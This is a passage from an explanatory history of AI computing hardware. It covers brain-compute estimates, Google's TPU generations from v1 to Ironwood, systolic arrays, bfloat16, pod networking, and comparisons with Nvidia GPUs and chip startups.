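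Byrnes replied by comparing the brain with GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. If the brain's sparse design saved a great deal of computation, the brain should get more thinking out of each operation than GPT-3 does. He estimated that the language areas of the cortex use 3 × 10^12 FLOP for one thought lasting 0.3 seconds, and that a forward and backward pass through GPT-3 uses a tenth of that. The usual rule of 6 FLOP per parameter gives about 10^12 FLOP for GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, which is closer to a third. The estimates are too rough for a factor of three to be meaningful, and whether one pass is equivalent to one thought is a matter of judgement. The comparison still supports his argument, because it gives no sign that dense hardware wastes computation by a factor of a thousand.

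He also did not think energy use was an obstacle. A chip that used a thousand times as much power as a brain would draw 20 kilowatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost about $2 an hour, which most employers would pay for a mind as capable as John von Neumann's.

Even if the commenters are right, a human-level mind would need a hundred gaming cards, or several hundred data-centre GPUs, instead of one gaming card. Brain-like chips that keep memory beside the arithmetic might reduce the hardware needed, but the objection doesn't show that they are necessary. Batching many copies of the same mind could also help, but only while the copies stay identical. Byrnes thinks a real AGI must keep learning as it works, and if each copy changes its own weights, the chip has to fetch a separate set for each one.

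The harder disagreement is about training. Byrnes points out that raising a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times the computation of one year of that engineer's work. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, put the same ratio at several hundred million for AI, apparently by extrapolating from language models. If a mind runs at 10^14 FLOP/s and its learning could run in parallel, an Ironwood pod at its peak could do the training computation in 50 minutes at a ratio of 20, but would need 1,400 years at a ratio of 300 million.

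One explanation, which Byrnes attributes to Carl Shulman, is that a human-sized brain would ideally learn for millions of years, but our ancestors died long before that, so human brains evolved to learn for less time than is ideal. Byrnes thinks there is some truth in this but suspects that the main reason is a difference in algorithms. If so, someone who found the brain's algorithm could train an AGI on hardware already in people's homes. Until then, the computing power needed for training depends on the methods researchers have, which came to rely on the GPU, a chip designed for video games.

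## 2012 to 2017: from graphics chips to Google's first TPUs

Graphics chips became the usual hardware for neural networks after an image-recognition result in 2012. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, describes a network with 60 million weights that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. A variant of it won that year's ImageNet competition, missing the correct label in its top five guesses for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

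They trained the network for five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580s, gaming cards that sold for $500 each. The network went through 1.2 million images 90 times. A forward pass on one image takes about 1.4 billion FLOP and the backward pass about twice that, so the whole run took about 4.6 × 10^17 FLOP. That is about 30% of what the two cards could have done at their peak rate in that time. One Ironwood chip at its 16-bit peak could do the same computation in a little over three minutes.

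Each card had only 3 gigabytes of memory, so the researchers put half of the network on each and let the cards exchange results only at certain layers. They wrote that the network's size was limited by GPU memory and by how long they were willing to train it, and that they could get better results by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets. This is consistent with Moravec's view, but they also credited a software change. Instead of artificial neurons with the usual S-shaped response, they used ones that output zero for any negative input and leave positive inputs unchanged. This cut the number of training steps sixfold in a smaller test network, and they said they could not have experimented with such large networks without it.

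### Why general processors stopped getting much faster

Nobody designed the GTX 580 for neural networks. For decades there had been little reason to design a chip for any single kind of program, because a customer who waited a few years got a much faster general processor. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, trace this speedup to a rule that the engineer Robert Dennard published in 1974. If a manufacturer halves a transistor's length, width and voltage, four times as many transistors fit in the same area, and each can switch twice as fast. Each switch takes an eighth of the energy, so the chip does eight times as much switching for the same power.

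Norman Jouppi, the senior architect of Google's first TPU, puts the end of Dennard's rule at around 2004 in *Architectures for the AI Era* (2025). Transistors kept shrinking, but designers could no longer lower the voltage without making chips unreliable, so packing in more transistors produced more heat. Manufacturers began putting several processors on each chip, which helps only with work that can run in parallel. If an eighth of a program has to run in sequence, no number of processors can make it more than eight times as fast. By 2018, single processors were improving so slowly that the next doubling in speed would have taken about twenty years.

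Horowitz (2014), in a keynote to chip designers, argued that power had replaced the number of transistors as the main limit on performance, and that further gains would require specialised chips. Neural networks were a good candidate for such chips because one type could handle speech, images and translation.

Engineers had built neural-network chips before. In 1995, researchers began using 25 workstations with a custom chip called T0 for speech recognition. Each ran trained networks 25 times as fast as an ordinary workstation. But ordinary processors were then doubling in speed every 18 months or so, so a 25-fold lead would last only about seven years. Twenty years later, processors were improving more slowly, and the same lead would have lasted much longer.

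### The voice-search projection

Google's engineers had discussed special hardware for their data centres since 2006. They decided against it because the few programs that would benefit could run on spare capacity for almost nothing. According to Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017), in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, a projection in 2013 changed their minds. If people used voice search for three minutes a day and neural networks did the speech recognition, Google would need twice as much computing in its data centres. (In a blog post that AIwire (2017) quotes, Jouppi dates the first worries to about 2011.)

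Google started an urgent project to build an inference chip with ten times the performance per dollar of a GPU, and bought ordinary GPUs for training. The chip went from design to working in data centres in 15 months. Ordinary processors could already run the networks for speech recognition, but at a cost that Google wanted to avoid.

Google's team first tried field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the customer can reconfigure after manufacture, but dropped them because the FPGAs of the time could not compete with GPUs. Microsoft did use FPGAs, in a project called Catapult. Each Catapult chip had 3,926 multipliers running at 200 million cycles per second and drew 25 watts. Google's TPU had 65,536 narrower multipliers running at 700 million cycles per second and typically drew 40 watts. An FPGA's owner can change its circuits when neural networks change, but has to write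 long programs in a hardware-design language to get good performance. TPU programs were 100 to 1,500 lines in TensorFlow, the software Google's researchers already used.

### Where the energy goes

Horowitz's 2014 keynote included estimates of how much energy each part of a computation uses, and Jouppi cites them as the reason for the TPU's design. The estimates are for 45-nanometre chips, a technology that was already several years old.

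| Operation | Energy in picojoules |
| --- | --- |
| 8-bit addition | 0.03 |
| 32-bit addition | 0.1 |
| 16-bit floating-point multiplication | 1.1 |
| 32-bit floating-point multiplication | 3.7 |
| Access to a register, the storage nearest the arithmetic | 6 |
| Access to the nearest cache | 10 |
| Control of one instruction | 20 to 40 |
| Access to memory outside the chip | 1,300 to 2,600 |

When a CPU adds two 8-bit numbers, it uses 20 to 40 picojoules to process the instruction and at least 6 to read the numbers from a register. The addition itself takes about a thousandth of the total. Fetching a number from outside the chip takes more than 40,000 times as much energy as the addition. A specialised chip therefore saves energy mainly on the steps other than arithmetic.

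Most of the saving comes from using each number many times after fetching it. Jouppi says the TPU reuses fetched data more than 100 times and cuts the energy overhead of each operation more than tenfold.

The chip also needs far fewer instructions. One 12-byte TPU instruction can multiply 200 rows of inputs by a block of 65,536 weights, which takes 13 million multiplications and about as many additions. Even if controlling that instruction took 40 picojoules, as on a CPU, the control energy per multiplication would be about three millionths of a picojoule. The TPU also has no caches and none of the circuits that CPUs use to predict which instruction comes next.

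Lower-precision arithmetic uses less energy and chip area. An 8-bit integer multiplication can take a sixth of the energy and a sixth of the area of a 16-bit floating-point one. For addition, the reductions are 13-fold in energy and 38-fold in area. Eight bits are usually enough to run a trained network.

Newer manufacturing has reduced the energy needed for all these operations, though unevenly. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, summarises a later update of Horowitz's estimates, which shows an average improvement of 2.6 times from 45 to 7 nanometres. On-chip memory improved by only 1.3 to 2.4 times, while access to outside memory improved by 6.3 times. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) gives about 0.15 picojoules for a 16-bit floating-point operation and 5 picojoules for each bit fetched from outside memory. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore still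 takes more than 500 times as much energy as one operation on it.

### How a systolic array works

The TPU reuses data mostly through a systolic array, a grid of simple cells that pass numbers to their neighbours every clock cycle. Computer scientists proposed the design in the 1970s, but mainstream chip designers had largely forgotten it by the time Google built the TPU.

A two-by-two grid is enough to show the method. Suppose two users each send a request of two numbers, the first 1 and 2, and the second 3 and 4. The weight matrix has 5 and 6 in its top row and 7 and 8 in its bottom row. Worked out by hand, the first user's results are 1×5 + 2×7 = 19 and 1×6 + 2×8 = 22. The second user's are 3×5 + 4×7 = 43 and 3×6 + 4×8 = 50.

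The array first loads one weight into each cell, where it stays. The first number of each request enters the top row from the left, and the second number enters the bottom row one cycle later. In every cycle, a cell multiplies the number arriving from the left by its weight and adds the sum arriving from above. It then passes the number to the right and the new sum down. Sums that leave the bottom row are finished results.

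| Cycle | Top left, weight 5 | Top right, weight 6 | Bottom left, weight 7 | Bottom right, weight 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1×5 = 5 | idle | idle | idle |
| 2 | 3×5 = 15 | 1×6 = 6 | 2×7 + 5 = 19 | idle |
| 3 | idle | 3×6 = 18 | 4×7 + 15 = 43 | 2×8 + 6 = 22 |
| 4 | idle | idle | idle | 4×8 + 18 = 50 |

The array reads each input from memory once and uses it twice, and it never stores an unfinished sum in memory. In the TPU's grid of 256 rows and 256 columns, each input is used 256 times. This saves power because reading the chip's large internal memory takes much more power than the arithmetic.

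In this example the cells are idle half the time. They are idle only at the start and end of a job, so a longer job leaves them idle for a smaller share of the time. A thousand requests would take 1,002 cycles and keep the cells busy 99.8% of the time.

A larger grid can be slower when much of it goes unused. One of Google's networks used a matrix of 600 rows and 600 columns. A grid 256 cells wide has to process it in nine pieces, which takes 18 microseconds. A grid 512 cells wide needs only four pieces, but each takes four times as long, for a total of 32 microseconds.

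### TPU v1's peak speed and its slow memory

The TPU's peak speed follows directly from the size of the grid. There are 256 × 256 = 65,536 cells, and each does one multiplication and one addition per cycle:

65,536 × 2 × 700,000,000 cycles per second ≈ 9.2 × 10^13 operations per second

This is the 92 trillion operations per second that Google reported. These operations use 8-bit integers, so the figure is not comparable with a GPU's FLOP/s. With 16-bit numbers, the chip runs at a quarter of this speed.

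The memory was much too slow for so many multipliers. Each second it delivered 34 gigabytes, or 34 billion 8-bit weights, while the grid could do 46 trillion multiplications. To keep the grid busy, the chip had to use each weight it fetched about 1,350 times, compared with about 316 for an Ironwood. Most of the networks served people who were waiting for an answer, so their developers preferred small batches and quick replies, although some at Google had expected them to collect requests into batches large enough to reuse the weights that often.

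### The 2017 comparison

Jouppi and colleagues measured the TPU on six networks that represented 95% of the neural-network inference in Google's data centres in July 2016. Two were multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which every input connects to every output, and these accounted for 61% of the load. Two were long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which process sequences such as sentences and accounted for 29%. Two were convolutional networks (CNNs), which are used mostly for images and accounted for 5%. One network helped rank search results, one was part of Google's translation system, and one was AlphaGo, the program that had beaten a human champion at Go.

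"In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit" (2017) compared the TPU with an Intel Haswell CPU and an Nvidia K80 GPU. A K80 card holds two processors, and the K80 figures are for one of them.

| | Haswell CPU | K80 GPU | TPU v1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peak, trillion operations per second | 1.3 (floating-point) | 2.8 (floating-point) | 92 (8-bit integer) |
| Memory bandwidth, gigabytes per second | 51 | 160 | 34 |
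| Power when busy, watts | 145 | 98 | 40 |

The TPU's advantage varied enormously from one network to another.

| Network | Requests per batch on the TPU | TPU speed achieved, trillion operations per second | K80 speed relative to the CPU | TPU speed relative to the CPU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MLP0 | 200 | 12.3 | 2.5 | 41.0 |
| MLP1 | 168 | 9.7 | 0.3 | 18.5 |
| LSTM0 | 64 | 3.7 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
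| LSTM1 | 96 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| CNN0 | 8 | 86.0 | 1.6 | 40.3 |
| CNN1 | 32 | 14.1 | 2.7 | 71.0 |

Memory limits caused most of the low speeds. MLP0 used each weight 200 times but needed to use it 1,350 times to reach the chip's peak. This limited it to about 15% of the peak, and it reached 13%. CNN0 got close to the peak because a convolutional network applies the same weights across an image.

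Jouppi and colleagues found that the TPU was on average 29 times as fast as the CPU and 15 times as fast as the GPU, when networks were weighted by how much Google used them. That average depends heavily on MLP0, which must have made up more than half of the load to produce these figures. On LSTM1, the TPU was no faster than the GPU.

Response time also played a large part in the TPU's lead. MLP0's developers required 99% of answers within 7 milliseconds. The GPU met this limit only with batches of 16, at which it handled about 13,500 requests per second. Batches of 64 raised this to 36,500, but took 8.3 milliseconds. The TPU could answer 225,000 per second within the limit, 17 times as many as the GPU. If the developers had accepted 8.3 milliseconds, the lead would have been between six- and eightfold. The TPU's timing was more predictable because it ran a single stream of instructions and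 had no caches. That predictability is an advantage for a service with a strict time limit, but it would have mattered much less for processing images overnight.

Google did not publish what it paid for chips, so the paper used power as a stand-in for total cost of ownership. Per watt that the accelerators added to a server, the TPU did 25 to 29 times as much work as the GPU and 41 to 83 times as much as the CPU. Per watt used by the whole server, it did 14 to 16 times as much as the GPU and 17 to 34 times as much as the CPU.

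Google made these measurements of its own chip, and some of its choices favoured the TPU. The CPU ran its networks in floating point. Google had converted only one network to 8-bit integers for the CPU, and that network ran about 3.5 times as fast as before. If the others had gained as much, the TPU would have done 12 to 24 times as much work per watt as the CPU, instead of 41 to 83 times.

The K80 was also an older design, from Nvidia's Kepler generation. Google excluded the newer Maxwell generation from the comparison because it lacked error protection for its internal memory. By the time the paper came out in 2017, Nvidia was selling the P40, which could do 47 trillion 8-bit operations per second at 250 watts. The TPU's peak speed per watt of rated power was about 66 times the K80's but only 6.5 times the P40's.

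Jouppi and colleagues replied that the P40 was not available in early 2015, and that nobody knew how much of its peak it would reach within a 7-millisecond limit. They also calculated that a TPU with the K80's type of memory would have been about three times as fast while using 10 more watts. Both points are fair, but much of the TPU's lead over the K80 came from 8-bit arithmetic, which Nvidia could add to a GPU without making it a TPU.

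On average, the TPU ran at less than a quarter of its peak speed. The paper explained that "low utilization of a huge, cheap resource" can still be cost-effective. The rush to finish also left no time to add power-saving features, so at 10% load the TPU drew 88% of its full power, while the CPU drew 56% of its own.

### What training requires

The first TPU could only run networks that other hardware had trained. In late 2014, while the chip was being manufactured, the team realised that training was limiting how many models Google could produce. Jouppi recalls that people thought a training chip would be too complicated, but the team decided to build one anyway, along with a supercomputer to put it in.

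*Google's Training Chips Revealed* (Norrie, Patil and colleagues, 2020) lists what makes training harder than inference: more computation, more memory, numbers with more bits, more changes to the program, and work that is harder to divide among chips. The first two follow from how a network learns. Suppose the forward pass multiplies an input x by a weight w. In the backward pass, the chip receives a number e, which measures how much a small change in the output w × x would change the network's error. The chip computes e × x, the weight's gradient, which determines how much to adjust the weight. It also computes e × w and sends that back to the previous layer. The backward pass therefore needs two multiplications where the forward pass needed one. The chip also has to store x until the backward pass, while a chip that only does inference can discard it straight away. These temporary values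 can take up ten times as much memory as the weights.

Training is harder to divide among chips than inference because every example contributes to the same set of weights. A company can serve twice as many users by adding a second, independent inference chip. In the usual method of training, each chip holds a copy of the weights and computes gradients for its share of the examples. All the chips then average their gradients and make the same adjustment to their weights before starting the next step. A network with 100 million weights has 400 megabytes of 32-bit gradients, and every chip has to exchange about that much data with others at each step, so slow links would leave the multipliers idle.

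### The design of TPU v2

Google needed many linked chips because a single TPU v2 would have taken between two and sixteen months to train one of its production networks. TPU v2 went into service in May 2017 in groups of 256 chips. Each group was a 16-by-16 grid whose opposite edges were also connected, so no chip was more than 16 steps from any other. Each chip had four links to its neighbours, and each link carried 62 gigabytes per second in each direction. Jouppi says these links were 50 times as fast as Ethernet, the standard data-centre network, and cost a tenth as much. The links could be simple because training sends data in a few predictable patterns.

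The new chip had 16 gigabytes of HBM with a bandwidth of 700 gigabytes per second, about 20 times TPU v1's. Its peak speed was 46 trillion FLOP/s, half of TPU v1's, but in 16-bit floating point instead of 8-bit integers. To keep its multipliers busy, it needed to use each 16-bit weight it read from memory only about 66 times.

Google also replaced the single large grid with two smaller ones, each 128 cells wide. In its simulations of convolutional networks, four grids of this size achieved 37 to 48% utilisation, while one grid 256 cells wide, which took up about the same area, achieved 22 to 30%. Grids 64 cells wide did slightly better, but their wiring needed more space.

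The team tried to invent only what it had to. The Next Platform's *What Chip Startups Can Learn from Google's TPU Design Team* reports that the team had a limited staff and budget despite Google's size. Jouppi says they started from a conventional processor that works on lists of numbers and added the matrix grids, much as the Cray-1 supercomputer of the 1970s had added list operations to earlier machines. This also let them start with a working compiler, the program that translates a researcher's code into instructions for the chip.

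A specialised chip is a bet that networks will still need the same operations when it is ready. Google nearly lost that bet in 2015, when researchers published batch normalisation, a method that rescales the numbers inside a network and can make training up to 14 times as fast. It became essential almost at once, and it required many operations that a multiplier grid can't do. The team was still designing TPU v2, so it could widen the part of the chip that handled them. If the method had appeared after manufacturing began, Google would have been left with a slower chip. Jouppi and colleagues report in their 2026 retrospective that the same basic design later handled transformers, which did not exist when the team drew it up. But according to Xu and colleagues, all such chips lose some of their energy advantage when a network doesn't fit the shapes the hardware is designed for.

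### Why bfloat16 favours range

Training needs wider numbers than inference because it adds up a huge number of tiny adjustments. The existing 16-bit floating-point format, FP16, has 5 bits for the exponent and 10 for the fraction, compared with bfloat16's 8 and 7. *ZipCCL* (2026) gives the value of a bfloat16 number as:

(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × 1.fraction

Suppose a gradient is 10^-8. The smallest positive number FP16 can hold is about 6 × 10^-8, so the gradient becomes zero and doesn't change the weight. Bfloat16 goes down to about 10^-38, so it can store the same gradient with an error of at most 0.4%. A small error in a gradient does little harm because millions of other examples also push the weight in roughly the right direction, but losing every small gradient is much worse.

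Bfloat16, by contrast, is imprecise when adding. The next number it can represent above 1 is 1.0078, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 leaves the weight at 1. TPUs therefore keep their running totals in 32 bits.

According to Jouppi, bfloat16 began as a way to save storage. Google's software already shortened 32-bit numbers by dropping their last 16 bits. The chip designers found that they could feed these shortened numbers to the multipliers and get the same results as the existing software. Researchers could then move a model between CPUs, GPUs and TPUs without retuning it. The format also made the chip smaller. A multiplier's area grows roughly with the square of the fraction's length, including one implicit bit, so a bfloat16 multiplier is about half the size of an FP16 one (8² compared with 11²).

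Researchers at Intel and Facebook tested bfloat16 in *A Study of BFLOAT16 for Deep Learning Training* (2019). They trained image, speech, language and recommendation networks with the format simulated in software, and matched 32-bit results in the same number of steps with the same settings. FP16 can work too, but programmers have to multiply the network's error by a large factor before the backward pass, so that small gradients don't round to zero, and then divide the gradients by the same factor.

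Google may have kept more range in bfloat16 than training needs. *Representation range needs for 16-bit neural network training* (2021) proposed 6 exponent bits and 9 fraction bits, which matched standard training with a mix of FP16 and 32-bit numbers on several vision and language networks. The stronger reason for using exactly 8 exponent bits is compatibility with 32-bit software, which proved to be a strong argument for the format. ZipCCL describes bfloat16 as the most common format for training large language models, including models from Meta, Alibaba and Mistral with no connection to TPUs.

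Google's rivals could copy most of what made these chips good. The systolic array was forty years old, memory makers sold HBM to anyone, and Intel and Arm soon announced their own chips with bfloat16. Competitors began reacting before TPU v2 appeared. Within four months of Google announcing the first TPU in May 2016, Intel had spent billions of dollars on two neural-network chip startups, and over 18 months venture investors put $1.5 billion into 45 more.

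## 2017 to 2022: whether owning the chips put Google ahead

If Google's rivals could copy a systolic array and buy the same memory, any lasting lead had to come from something harder to imitate, most likely scale. Google linked 256 TPUs into one machine in 2017 and 4,096 by 2021, and it soon had dozens of the larger machines. Yet OpenAI trained the language models that drew the most attention in these years, GPT-3 and ChatGPT, on Nvidia GPUs.

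### From 256 chips to 9,216

Google calls a group of directly linked TPUs a pod. In their 2026 retrospective, Jouppi and colleagues give figures for five generations of training chips.

| Chip and year | Peak per chip at 16 bits, trillion FLOP/s | Memory bandwidth, gigabytes per second | Chips per pod | Peak per pod at 16 bits, 10^18 FLOP/s | Rated power of a pod, relative to TPU v2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
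| TPU v2 (2017) | 46 | 700 | 256 | 0.01 | 1 |
| TPU v3 (2018) | 123 | 900 | 1,024 | 0.13 | 5.6 |
| TPU v4 (2021) | 275 | 1,200 | 4,096 | 1.1 | 20 |
| TPU v5p (2023) | 459 | 2,765 | 8,960 | 4.1 | 67 |
| Ironwood (2025) | 2,307 | 7,300 | 9,216 | 21.3 | 123 |

Google says Ironwood is about 100 times as fast as TPU v2 per chip and 3,600 times as fast per pod. Those figures compare Ironwood's 8-bit speed with TPU v2's 16-bit speed, which doubles the gain. At 16 bits, each chip is 50 times as fast and each pod holds 36 times as many chips, making a pod 1,800 times as fast. Much of that growth comes from building a bigger machine that uses more electricity.

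Over these eight years, peak arithmetic rate rose fiftyfold, but memory bandwidth rose only tenfold. Bandwidth limits how fast a chip can generate text for one user, so that speed rose about tenfold.

### Direct links and optical switches

TPU v3 pods kept the flat grid of TPU v2, with its opposite edges joined, a layout that scales badly. In a grid of 64 by 64 chips, a message may need 64 steps to arrive, and only 128 links connect the two halves. TPU v4 arranges the same number of chips, 4,096, in a cube of 16 by 16 by 16, where the longest route is 24 steps and 512 links connect the halves. The difference matters for any job in which half the chips need data from the other half.

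The cube's wrap-around connections are too long for electrical cables. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) describes how Google used optical fibres instead. Each rack holds a small cube of 64 chips, joined by electrical cables. The small cube has six faces with 16 links each, so 96 fibres leave the rack, in 48 pairs from opposite faces. Each pair goes to a different one of 48 switches. With 64 racks, every switch receives 128 fibres.

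Inside the switch, tiny movable mirrors reflect the light from one fibre into another. The switch doesn't read the data or route individual messages, so it needs very little power. It can only join fibres one to one, and moving a mirror takes milliseconds, far too slow for sorting individual messages. Google sets the mirrors before a training job starts and keeps them in place until it ends. The whole optical system, including the fibres, accounts for under 5% of a pod's cost and under 3% of its power.

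The main benefit is that a pod can keep working when parts of it fail. An ordinary server controls every four TPU v4 chips, so a full pod depends on 1,024 servers. If each one works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, all of them work at once only 36% of the time. At 99% each, that happens about once in 30,000 tries. (A TPU v3 pod had 128 servers, so at 99.9% the whole pod was available 88% of the time, which is tolerable.)

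With the switches, a broken server disables only its own rack. At 99% server reliability, about 54 of the 64 racks are fully working at once. A job that needs 3,072 chips can use any 48 of them, which the mirrors connect into a complete grid. Google could also use each rack as soon as it was installed, whereas one late delivery used to hold up an entire TPU v3 pod.

Users can also change the shape of the grid to fit their model. For one language model on 512 chips, an automated search found a shape and a way of dividing the model that made it run 2.3 times as fast as a novice's choice did. In the other test case, GPT-3's training, the search improved on an expert's configuration by only 20%.

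Google's network was an advantage, but a rival with standard equipment could still train very large models. GPU clusters usually join small groups of GPUs with Nvidia's own links and connect the groups through InfiniBand, a network that routes messages electronically. Google simulated TPU v4 with a similar arrangement. Exchanging gradients took 1.8 to 2.4 times as long, but because chips spend only part of their time communicating, Jouppi and colleagues concede that training might slow down by as little as 10%. They consider the network's gains in reliability and flexibility more important.

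Larger machines also make more undetected errors. A slightly defective chip may compute a wrong number without crashing, and the error then spreads through the shared weights. Ironwood repeats a random sample of its calculations on other circuits during idle moments and compares the results. Google reports that this check has caught defective chips that passed every other test.

### Why an older design suited the Transformer

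Google designed TPU v2 before its researchers published the Transformer in 2017. By April 2019 Transformers made up 21% of the work on Google's TPUs, and by October 2022 they made up 57% of training on TPU v4. In 2026 the share was 74%. The share of recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time, fell from 29% in 2016 to under 0.5%.

The TPU team had built its chips for large matrix multiplications instead of tailoring them to recurrent networks, which would have been a waste once the Transformer arrived. A Transformer processes all the words of a training text at once, so most of its work consists of such multiplications. A separate unit on the chip handles the remaining steps, such as turning scores into percentages. According to Jouppi and colleagues, the block diagram of TPU v2 still describes Ironwood, which has more and larger versions of the same parts.

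Google did keep one specialised part in its TPUs, the circuits for recommendation models, because it had a steady use for them. These models, which rank advertisements and videos, look up entries in tables too large for one chip's memory. TPUs have included circuits for these lookups since 2017. On TPU v4, the circuits make the models run five to seven times as fast and take up about 5% of the chip's area. Few GPU buyers would have asked for them, but recommendation models made up a quarter of Google's training work.

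### Nvidia's answer

Nvidia put matrix units into its GPUs in 2017, the same year TPU v2 went into service. Its V100 had 640 of these "tensor cores", each of which could multiply two 4-by-4 matrices in a cycle. This takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions, so at 1.53 billion cycles per second the chip's peak was:

640 × 128 × 1,530,000,000 ≈ 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s

That was nearly three times TPU v2's peak and about equal to TPU v3's. Google had lost any lead it had in raw matrix arithmetic within a year of first announcing the TPU. Small matrix units reuse data less, however. A number entering one of TPU v4's grids takes part in 128 multiplications, compared with four in a tensor core of Nvidia's next chip, the A100. The GPU therefore has to read its on-chip memory more often, which uses more energy.

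Nvidia's other strength was CUDA, the software it released in 2007 for writing general programs on its GPUs. Researchers had used it for neural networks since before the 2012 ImageNet result, and by the late 2010s they could draw on years of shared code. Students could learn CUDA on a gaming card at home. Google did not sell TPUs in this period. Outsiders could rent them from 2018, but had to use Google's cloud and software.

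Most of the work of switching chips comes from the unusual parts of a program. Standard operations, such as matrix multiplication, run on either chip with little change. But engineers often write their own routines for the slowest steps and tune them to one chip's memory sizes and timing. They have to rewrite those routines for a new chip, and until they do, the new chip may be slower despite a higher peak speed. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020), an essay from Google's research division, describes how code optimised for one type of hardware often runs very inefficiently on another.

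Google's programs already ran on TPUs, and its model developers could tune those programs for the next chip before anyone outside the company had seen it. By 2022 Google did more than 90% of its training on TPUs.

### TPU v4 against the A100

The fairest comparison between Google's and Nvidia's chips is TPU v4 against the A100, since both went into use around 2020 and were made on a 7-nanometre process.

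| | TPU v4 | Nvidia A100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Peak at 16 bits, trillion FLOP/s | 275 | 312 |
| Memory, gigabytes | 32 | 80 |
| Memory bandwidth, gigabytes per second | 1,200 | 2,039 |
| Chip area, square millimetres | under 600 | 826 |
| Average power, training BERT | 197 W | 380 W |
| Average power, training ResNet | 206 W | 273 W |

Jouppi and colleagues took the speeds from MLPerf, a contest in which companies report how long their systems take to train certain networks to a set quality. With about 4,100 chips on each side, TPU v4 was 1.15 times as fast on BERT, a language network, and 1.67 times as fast on ResNet, an image network. TPU v4 also did about 2.2 times as much work per watt on both networks, although that figure combines these speeds with power figures from smaller systems of 64 chips.

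These results have serious limits. Companies choose how many chips to enter, and the rules don't require entries to have equal cost or power. MLPerf had no large language model at the time, so it left out the task that mattered most. Google measured the power itself, using its own data centre for the TPUs and rented Microsoft machines for the GPUs. Google also left out Nvidia's H100, announced in 2022, because it could not yet rent one and considered it comparable to a later TPU.

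The table also suggests that the A100 should outperform TPU v4 at generating text for one user, which depends on memory bandwidth. The A100 has 1.7 times as much bandwidth and can hold two and a half times as many weights. TPU v4's advantage in training these two networks therefore may not extend to running a chatbot.

### Google's machines and OpenAI's models

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) introduced GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the training run took 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. OpenAI trained the model on V100 GPUs in a cluster that Microsoft built.

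Google could have performed the computation used to train GPT-3. A single TPU v3 pod, which it had from 2018, would have needed a little over three months, assuming it ran at 30% of its peak, which is a guess. Google's engineers found TPU v3's fixed flat grid awkward for large language models, and there were too few of the chips to train many such models. The next generation, TPU v4, removed the difficulty. Google trained PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, over 50 days on 6,144 TPU v4 chips, which is more than one pod holds. The chips sustained 57.8% of their peak. At that utilisation, one TPU v4 pod could repeat GPT-3's training in less than six days.

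By the spring of 2022, Google had trained a language model three times the size of GPT-3 on its own chips. That November, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had built on a successor of GPT-3 and trained further on people's judgements of its answers. Google had nothing comparable open to the public. A faster chip would not have changed that, because Google already had the computing power but had not decided to build and release such a product.

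Google owned its chips but still had to choose what to run on them, and it had profitable services to maintain. In October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out, large language models made up 31% of the training on TPU v4. BERT-type models, which Google used for tasks such as understanding text, made up 26%, and recommendation models made up 24%.

The money at stake in a single training run was also modest. Hooker cites an estimate that GPT-3 cost over $12 million to train. A chip that halved that cost would have saved about $6 million. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, so the saving could hardly have decided whether OpenAI went ahead. By Hooker's figures, designing a new chip takes two to three years and costs $30 million to $80 million. If the chip halves computing costs, its owner has to replace $60 million to $160 million worth of computing to recover the cost of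 the design.

A cheaper chip allows more experiments and larger runs for the same budget, which becomes more valuable as budgets grow. Matching a 4,096-chip TPU v4 pod would have taken about 4,700 A100s on BERT and about 6,800 on ResNet. A rival with enough money could close that gap by buying more GPUs, provided Nvidia had them to sell and the rival had the electricity to run them. It is much harder to buy a research team that knows what to train, or an organisation willing to release the result.

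Comparing PaLM with GPT-3 can't show which chips are better for making good models, because the two also differ in size, data and training method. Either company could have trained either model on the other's chips. Google's later record shows that owning TPUs was not a disadvantage. It trained Gemini 2.5 on several TPU v5p pods in more than one data centre, a scale that few companies could match.

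### What became of the rivals

After the first TPU, investment in AI chip start-ups grew to about $3 billion a year across more than 100 companies. Intel bought one of the earliest, Nervana, in 2016 and another, Habana, in 2019. In 2020 it stopped developing Nervana's chips in favour of Habana's. Intel had money and chip factories, but it never found customers on anything like Nvidia's scale.

Graphcore, a British company, made a more unusual chip, with 1,472 small cores, 900 megabytes of memory on the chip itself, and no HBM. On-chip memory is very fast, so the design works well for networks that fit in it. GPT-3's weights take up 350 gigabytes at 16 bits, so just holding them would take about 390 Graphcore chips. Even on the smaller networks in MLPerf, 256 TPU v4 chips were more than four times as fast as 256 of Graphcore's, although the two chips had nearly the same peak speed. SoftBank,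 a Japanese investment group, bought Graphcore in 2024.

Cerebras also relied on memory built into the chip, but its chip was far larger. Manufacturers normally cut a silicon wafer into dozens of processors. Cerebras leaves it whole, and the version it introduced in 2024 has 44 gigabytes of memory on the wafer, so eight wafers can hold GPT-3's weights. *The 10 Hottest AI Chips Of 2026* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company went public in 2026. Cerebras now advertises up to 30 times as many tokens per second for each user as GPUs provide. That figure is the company's own, but it is plausible that its chips are faster, because the speed of generating text for one user depends mainly on memory speed. Cerebras has found more of a market for running models quickly than for training them.

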